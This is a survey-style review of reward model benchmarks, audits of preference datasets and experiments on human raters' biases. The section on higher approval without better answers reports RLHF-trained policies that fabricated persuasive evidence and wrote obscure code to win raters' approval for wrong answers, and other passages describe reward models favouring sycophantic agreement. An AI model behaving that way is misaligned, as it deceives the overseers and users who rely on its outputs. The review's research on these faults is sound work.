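Developers care about these scores mainly as a quick way to predict how good a policy will be after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that accuracy on a fixed set of preferences became the standard measure without much evidence that it predicts this.

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n performance well. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 for ten legal judges choosing among four responses, though they used only 100 questions. The differences between judges were also small, with the best raising the average score from 51.0 to 54.3 and the worst lowering it to 50.9.

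Best-of-n resembles the benchmark task, since the reward model chooses among responses that already exist. Training with reinforcement learning is less predictable. RewardBench 2 used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about equal quality.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even though both were descended from Llama 3.1, or when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used to train the policy. A fixed benchmark cannot detect either of these distribution shifts, because its responses do not come from the policy being trained.

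To test the forecast with human users, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose DPO training pairs for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous responses. Over 12,190 votes, the policies' scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, which means that people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama model, including the one trained on pairs chosen by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest reward model in the test.

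The best predictor was accuracy on earlier votes from the same website. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, probably because a policy can exploit any weakness during training. Among these models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome.

Nine reward models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, and the same kind of voter supplied both the votes used to test the reward models and the votes used to judge the policies trained with them. If these voters favour certain formatting, a reward model that shares their preference will look accurate and will also produce a policy they like. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the correlation with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while the correlation with accuracy on verifiable answers did not change.

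Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy writes correct and wrong answers equally often, and β is 0.1. If every correct answer scores 0.01 points higher than every wrong one, the ideal policy after training is correct 52.5% of the time. If the gap is 0.5 points, it is correct 99.3% of the time. Both reward models have a benchmark accuracy of 100%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that wrong scores differ in their effects on training and are not always harmful, whereas accuracy counts every misranked example equally.

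More detailed benchmarks may better predict the quality of language models trained with a reward model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) divides preferences into six dimensions and reports a strong correlation between its scores and that quality. *RewardBench 2* recommends that developers adapt the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own setup instead of using the finished model.

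## What audits of preference datasets show

An audit of preference data compares the responses raters preferred with those they rejected to find which features predict their choices. If length predicts them, for example, a reward model trained on the data can learn to score responses by length. Benchmark scores don't show what a reward model learned from its raters, only how often it is right.

### How an audit works

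Researchers first record, for every pair, which response has more of each feature. A program can count words, but a language model usually has to judge features such as politeness. The researchers then fit a formula that predicts the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with this weighted sum in place of the score gap. If two responses differ only in one feature, and its weight is 0.24, the formula predicts that raters choose the response with more of it 56% of the time.

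Fitting all the weights together helps to separate features that often occur together, such as length and lists, but only if someone recorded those features. If longer answers are also more accurate and nobody recorded accuracy, the weight on length will include the effect of accuracy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, where crowd workers made the choices. GPT-4 judged 23 features of each pair. Together these features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

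A list of features written in advance can miss preferences that nobody expected. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a small neural network to find the features. The network represents the difference between two responses with about four of 32 possible features, and GPT-5 then describes each feature in words. Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting which response raters preferred.

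These methods find correlations. To test whether a reward model responds to a feature itself, researchers need pairs of responses that differ only in that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues made such pairs for five features. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that both would have similar side effects from rewriting.

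The researchers measured skew and miscalibration in four reward models. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority vote of three people. People voted on 100 pairs for each feature. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions required knowledge of language technology.

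| Feature added | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and structure | 89.5% | about the same | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 57% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Agreement with the user | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the agreement rates in the paper's appendix, which leave out ties and three-way splits. It shows how uncertain the human majority is for some features. Three people choosing at random between two responses would all agree 25% of the time, though the comparison is inexact because people could also declare a tie. On length and agreement with the user, all three people agreed no more often than that, so part of the reward models' miscalibration on those features reflects disagreement between people.

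Averaged over the features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The correlation between a response having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive for models. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because the reward model tended to choose responses with more of a feature, while people on average slightly preferred those with less.

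### Length

People preferred the longer version in a third of the controlled pairs, while reward models scored it higher in 60%. The longer versions may differ in more than length. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and says that people "may" benefit. A reward model could be responding to the detail, the technical words or the caution.

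Mathematics allows a cleaner test of length bias, because an answer can become longer and stay correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each of many school math problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had a language model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

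Fein and colleagues gave this test to five reward models, and all of them failed, but in different directions. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance when the answers were of normal length, but it usually preferred the expanded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. A developer who assumes that reward models favour long answers could therefore add a length penalty to a model that already penalises length.

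### Lists and formatting

Ratings from real people show a large preference for lists. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning a Chatbot Arena vote by 19 points at equal length. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries, responses written in paragraphs did 48 points worse than responses written in bullet points.

Although 89.5% is the highest skew in the table, it is the weakest evidence that a reward model misjudges people's preferences. People chose the structured version about as often, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 13% of pairs, so if favoring structure is an error, raters and reward models share it.

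Although raters in Community Alignment prefer lists on average, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs. Raters differed more on this feature than on any other in the dataset. A reward model trained without rater identities will score lists higher for everyone.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced the preference for structured responses to the data used to train their four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. They describe these choices as human, but the collection merges several datasets, so people may not have made all of the choices.

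### Jargon and vagueness

Jargon shows how a weak correlation in the data can mislead a reward model. In the same sample, when only one of the two responses used jargon, it was the chosen response 54.4% of the time, probably because technical words often come with expert knowledge. In the controlled pairs, which are meant to vary the wording without changing the knowledge, people chose the response with jargon only 20.9% of the time, but the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time.

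Reward models also seem to have been unable to predict when people would accept jargon. If they had chosen jargon 47.5% of the time regardless of what people preferred, they would have disagreed with people on about 49% of pairs. They actually disagreed on over 50%.

Miscalibration was also above 50% for vagueness. One question asked how researchers in language technology had studied clarification questions. The specific answer described particular kinds of model and what they had made possible, while the vague one mentioned objectives, data, technology, evaluation and future directions without explaining any of them. People preferred the specific answer, but a reward model preferred the vague one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise broad statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. The researchers judged these pairs themselves, so their expectations could have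 influenced the votes. All 100 questions came from a single field or imitated questions from it.

### Agreement with the user

Among the 23 features in Sharma and colleagues' audit, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response the crowd workers chose. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen. When the user is wrong, it is therefore uncertain whether workers will choose the truthful response or the one that agrees with the user.

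The audit didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, although agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in three datasets of human choices. A language model identified claims in users' messages, judged whether each was valid, and rated how far each response agreed with it. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers on about 92% of nearly 400 examples.

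The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

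Excluding the many ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate.

That describes HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the margin was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid facts. For example, a voter might reward a chatbot for endorsing a bad decision about a friend. The estimate of 23.4 may be imprecise, because the paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, and an estimate from only 100 could be off by about 13 points in either direction. When stakes were higher, the margin was larger in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

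The difference between the datasets may come from the raters' role. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowd workers chose as if they had written the requests. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who wrote the prompt are the most biased, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to 266 common misconceptions, where the user is definitely wrong. The Claude 2 reward model, trained on both human and AI judgements, scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no explanation, so some of this may be a preference for detail. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

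Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so those who chose the agreeing response seem to have been persuaded rather than flattered. To make the test severe, the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing responses for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

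AI judges may favour agreement more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the controlled pairs. The models chose the more agreeable version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. If newer judges behave the same way, replacing human ratings with AI ones could make sycophancy worse.

### Expressed certainty

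Raters seem to dislike hedging more than they like confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four datasets behind OpenAssistant's reward model, three of human choices and one that is synthetic, judging by its name. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%), so there is no sign that raters favour them.

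The reward model's penalty on hedging was much larger. Given a question about a country's capital, it scored plain openings such as "The answer is" at 4.03 on average, confident openings at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies a 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred. But the model scored only the opening words, without an answer, and raters rarely see such fragments. The large gap may therefore combine a small rater bias with extrapolation error.

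Raters could also be rejecting hedged answers because those answers are wrong more often. In the same paper's multiple-choice tests, language models were correct 32% of the time when they expressed doubt and 53% of the time when they expressed certainty, compared with 25% for guessing.

Fein and colleagues ruled out this explanation by changing only the opening. One version began "The answer is", the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". If the answer is wrong, the hedged version should score higher because it misleads the reader less. All five reward models scored the direct version higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. These tests used known answers, so they show a fault in the reward models but not how people would have chosen.

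Datasets also differ in how raters judge firm and uncertain answers. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse at equal length, and on Reddit, unqualified answers did 8 points better. But in PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, raters marked down both firm opinions (−8 points) and refusals to take any position (−14). A reward model that learned to reward firm answers from medical questions on Reddit might therefore score political answers inaccurately.

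### Tone, topic and familiar phrasing

Movva and colleagues found other preferences that reverse between datasets. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, but raters for HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavoured them. Crowd workers for HH-RLHF preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters marked refusals down by 31 points, often in favour of unsafe answers. Developers who mix these datasets therefore train the reward model on contradictory preferences.

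The refusals had a large effect on reward models trained on the Chatbot Arena votes. One based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 8.9% accurate on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed the preference most strongly, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate ratings. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Three quarters of the raters identified as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject probably isn't the reason. The examples suggest that these responses brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to penalise the topic itself and so underrate good answers about energy policy.

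Fein and colleagues report that reward models also systematically raise or lower a response's score according to how closely it resembles the writing of specific language models. In the GENIES experiments, reward models often favored the response to which an untuned model assigned the higher probability. Neither result shows that human raters prefer familiar phrasing, but an audit can test this by checking whether people choose the likelier of two equally correct responses.

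A penalty on informal language might also affect people who write in a dialect such as African American Language. Testing for this requires pairs that express the same content in the dialect and in standard English, because a penalty on jokes, slang and exclamation marks doesn't establish that dialect is penalized too.

### When the favoured answer may really be better

A longer answer often contains more information, and a list can be easier to read. If so, raters who choose them are judging quality correctly, and the preference a reward model learns from them is not an error.

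Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) defend this view for length in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using GPT-4's judgements instead of people's. Repeating a response three times or padding it with unrelated detail made it lose more often. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Prompting GPT-4 for rich, relevant and logical detail raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

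GPT-4 therefore did not reward length itself. But Hu and colleagues measure information by a statistic that rises with word count, and they assume that information contributes to quality without testing whether readers need the extra information. In one example, people preferred a concise answer while GPT-4 chose one several hundred words longer. When Hu and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, GPT-4 and people agreed.

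The designs in this section answer different parts of the objection.

| Design | Who made the choices | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for word count (Movva and colleagues) | People | Formatted answers won because they were longer | They were clearer or more accurate |
| Separating valid from invalid claims (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | People | Agreement won only because the user was right | The agreeing response was better in another way |
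| Comparing responses of similar length (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-4 | One response won by being longer | People would have chosen differently |
| Adding one feature by rewriting (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Reward models, AI judges and people | Most differences in content | Rewriting changed something else |
| Keeping the answer the same (Fein and colleagues) | Reward models | The feature signalled a correct answer | Raters did not cause the fault |

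The objection is persuasive about length in ordinary preference data, where longer responses usually contain more. It fails when reward models score a padded answer above a short one that people prefer, or score a correct answer below a wrong one because of its length. Whether it holds for lists remains largely open, because people choose lists even in controlled pairs. Finding out whether readers learn more from lists would require testing their understanding, since another vote would only record the same preference.

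The clearest fault in reward models is their bias against hedging. When two answers were equally wrong, every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested scored the confident one above the hedged one, even though it was no more detailed.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

If a reward model has learned from its data that jargon signals quality, a developer can add pairs in which the response with jargon is worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs where neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and left the chosen response unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs.

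| Feature | Change in skew (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Lists and structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

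Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. Nearly all the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon, the only two features for which the interval excludes zero. Reward models already chose lists and agreement no more often than people did, so pushing them further away from those features was unlikely to help.

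Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced the reward models' preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human 33.7%. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. However, GPT-4o produced both the training and test pairs from the same kind of rewriting instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's version of jargon better than jargon in general.

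A successful audit doesn't guarantee that such a correction worked. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that an auditor cannot tell from scores on a fixed dataset whether a correction removed a bias or shifted the reward model's reliance to a related feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. The difference appears only in the new responses that a policy writes when it optimises the corrected score. In one of their experiments, a length penalty made the policy's answers shorter but also overconfident.

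A review of 30 published corrections to reward models found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved. The review recommends testing a corrected reward model on responses that were selected using it or produced by a model trained with it, while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

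## Experiments on the raters themselves

An audit can rarely show whether raters were wrong to favour a feature. Researchers can test this by giving raters responses whose quality is already known, or by changing one condition and seeing whether the ratings change.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters overlook mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they asked the models to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex, or left the style open. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in 1,500 responses. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

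| Style | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in three times as many cautious responses as assertive ones, although the researchers found errors in only half as many cautious responses as assertive ones. Each of the researchers' rates comes from at most 60 responses and could be off by about 10 percentage points, and the researchers knew what the experiment was testing. But crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers in every style, and the gap was largest for assertive responses.

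The instructions changed more than tone. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording as well as a test that adds a hedge to an otherwise identical answer.

In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers gave 900 responses an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same responses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. Raters cannot penalise errors they miss, so if they often miss these, a reward model trained on overall ratings learns little about accuracy.

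In some pairs, Hosking and colleagues included a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also more often marked it as factually wrong or self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of a response and then judge its details accordingly.

### Higher approval without better answers

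The models in Hosking and colleagues' experiments were not optimized for the approval of these particular raters. Training on ratings rewards a policy for winning approval, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a policy's work before and after such training.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers with relevant experience, and the ten for the programming task were students who knew Python well. Raters earned a bonus for each correct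 judgement and did not know whether a response came from the policy before or after training.

The researchers trained the reading policy with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming there were too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests, which resembled the tests raters wrote.

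| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct responses barely changed. With only two possible answers, raters who simply lacked information would have been wrong about half the time. The actual error rate was 58.5%, so the arguments must have misled the raters.

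Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors when judging the trained policy, so the result is not due to a few gullible people. The programming raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the policy's answers improved and raters accepted its mistakes far less often.

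The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The programming policy wrote tangled code, so raters had to rely on tests. In one example, its incorrect program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

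The time limit may have contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. But every rater had the same limit, so the experiment does not show how much the effect would shrink with more time. Both policies also had only 7 billion parameters.

### A slight preference for certain words

Raters may also favour particular words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a small Llama model before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions and match human preferences. They had both versions continue abstracts from medical research papers. The trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, up from 0.6, and "underscore" 124.9 times, up from 4.3.

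To test whether raters could have caused the trained model to use certain words more often, researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of nearly equal length. One abstract in each pair contained many of these words, and the other contained few. The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Almost 47% of the participants failed attention checks, answered too quickly or completed too few pairs. The rest provided 4,039 ratings and chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

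The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they report it as highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in all. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0% rather than from the 50% expected by chance. The regression's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

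If real, a preference this small would be hard to notice in a dataset, but training could magnify it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a score advantage of 0.10 points. With β at 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the favoured abstract relative to the other by about 2.6. The abstracts differed in many words, so the advantage of any single word would be smaller.

Raters did not favour every overused word. When only one abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", they chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they had come to associate the word with AI. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), by the same researchers, had reported a similar reaction to "delve" in an exploratory study with 201 participants in India.

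If the preference exists, it is not clearly an error, because neither abstract was the correct one. Juzek and Ward suggest that younger raters may write this way themselves, or that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Only the second explanation would make the preference a bias in the sense used here, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations.

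### Why agreement does not reveal a shared bias

Developers often check ratings by measuring how often raters agree. This identifies careless raters, but it can't detect a bias that all the raters share.

Suppose one answer is correct but cautious, the other is wrong but assertive, and each rater independently picks the wrong one 80% of the time. Two raters will both pick the wrong answer 64% of the time and both pick the correct one 4% of the time, so they will agree 68% of the time. They would agree just as often if each picked the correct answer 80% of the time.

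This happened among Wen and colleagues' programming raters. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were the only source of agreement, two raters' verdicts would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Most of their agreement must therefore have come from something else, such as writing the same simple tests.

Hosking and colleagues likewise describe their crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors as good, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when raters miss most errors, they agree mainly because they miss the same ones.

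Testing a reward model on new ratings from the same people is a weak check for bias, because a model that has learned the raters' bias will predict those ratings well.

### The rater's state of mind

Working conditions could cause a bias that many raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stress changes how raters judge responses. They expect distressed raters to favour responses that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. A reward model could then learn this preference from raters who would have chosen differently when less stressed.

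The paper presents an argument and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of raters. Averaging ratings would not remove the effect, because raters would share the bias. The paper uses a calculation to illustrate how large the effect could be. If strain affects 20% of ratings and makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, the overall preference shifts by 3 percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%. The fitted score gap then grows by 0.12 points.

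Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may also shift their ratings together. In a hypothetical example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. Their ratings carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The correlation does not make the average shift larger, but it makes the dataset less precise than its size suggests.

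The evidence that annotators work under strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reporters and researchers have documented violent material, high workloads and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. Researchers could test their idea most directly by following individual raters over time and checking whether their choices change as they see more distressing prompts. If the choices stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the idea. Companies keep the records needed for this test private.

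The planned pilot instead examines three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of training. Each version would answer 200 prompts five times, and software would measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user. The pilot can show whether these measurements are reliable, but not whether stressed raters caused the validation, because GPT-4o rather than people supplied the new preference ratings used to train the model.

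### Raters with different backgrounds

A different group of raters can also prefer different responses. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. The researchers used these ratings to rank the models overall and within separate groups. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model of the same size was seven places higher among participants in Africa.

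These shifts are partly due to chance, since rankings from samples of only 100 people varied widely. Rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. People still gave different ratings when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the US sample as a whole liked their choice, if anything, slightly more than the choice of a representative group of 100 Americans, but non-white participants liked it less. A higher average rating can therefore hide a loss to a minority, as the theory of hidden context predicts. Even the most popular model, when shown with three others, had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's first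 choice.

These differences don't show that any group rated wrongly. Many of the conversations were about values and politics, which often have no correct answer to compare a rating with. PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the models limited most responses to about 50 words. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the dataset to study personalised models, notes that the responses come from 2023 models.

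### Where expertise changes the verdict

Whether experts judge differently from crowdworkers depends on the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had an expert relabel 120 TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of the comments, but with a language model's labels on only 76%.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the reverse in other text-labelling tasks. Its 165 US crowdworkers agreed less with other human annotators' labels than language models did. Neither study involved choosing between two responses, so both are only indirect evidence about preference data.

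Experts do not share a single standard for judging emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 responses. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.80 on how far a response soothes the user, 0.69 on how far it reframes the problem and 0.40 on how far it endorses the user. The figure for endorsement is uncertain (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64), but it concerns a judgement closely related to sycophancy. If experts cannot agree on when a response endorses too much, their ratings will not settle which response a reward model should prefer.

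In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgements and mostly agreed. The paper still argues against treating their labels as ground truth, because their disagreements were reasonable. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) also argues that disagreement among experts is not just an error to remove from the data.

### Raters who use AI

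A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better supplies an AI preference that the developer records as human. There seems to be no public estimate of how common this is among preference raters. As a precaution, Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from using AI to write their answers, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting.

A language model can influence raters even when they don't hand it the whole task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave crowdworkers a model's suggested labels for a deliberately ambiguous task and found that their answers shifted towards the suggestions, an effect called anchoring. The paper did not test experts, and notes that they might resist more.

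Raters who consult the same language model can pick up the same mistakes. In the TikTok study, the model sometimes inferred that a comment was about immigrants when the expert thought the text did not support this. Raters who accepted its suggestions would agree with one another more often, so their work would appear more reliable on an ordinary agreement check. In preference data, raters could pick up AI judges' preference for responses that agree with the user.

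### Which biases have been shown

Researchers often explain raters' errors with well-known findings from psychology, but they have tested only some of these in rating tasks.

| Proposed bias | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Raters overlook errors in assertive responses | Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' error counts with their own | Shown, though content changed along with tone |
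| Invented evidence persuades raters | Wen and colleagues used questions with known answers and collected raters' explanations | Shown under time limits |
| A list of errors changes what raters value | Hosking and colleagues compared raters who had and had not marked errors first | Shown |
| A poor first impression colours judgements of detail | Raters reported false errors in irrelevant responses | Effect shown, cause inferred |
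| Raters anchor on an AI's suggestion | *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* supplied suggested labels | Shown for labelling text, not for choosing between responses |
| Raters anchor on numbers or favour one side of the screen | Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers, and Juzek and Ward randomised the sides | Assumed as a precaution |
| Distressed raters favour validation | Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research on mood and attachment | Inferred from general psychology |

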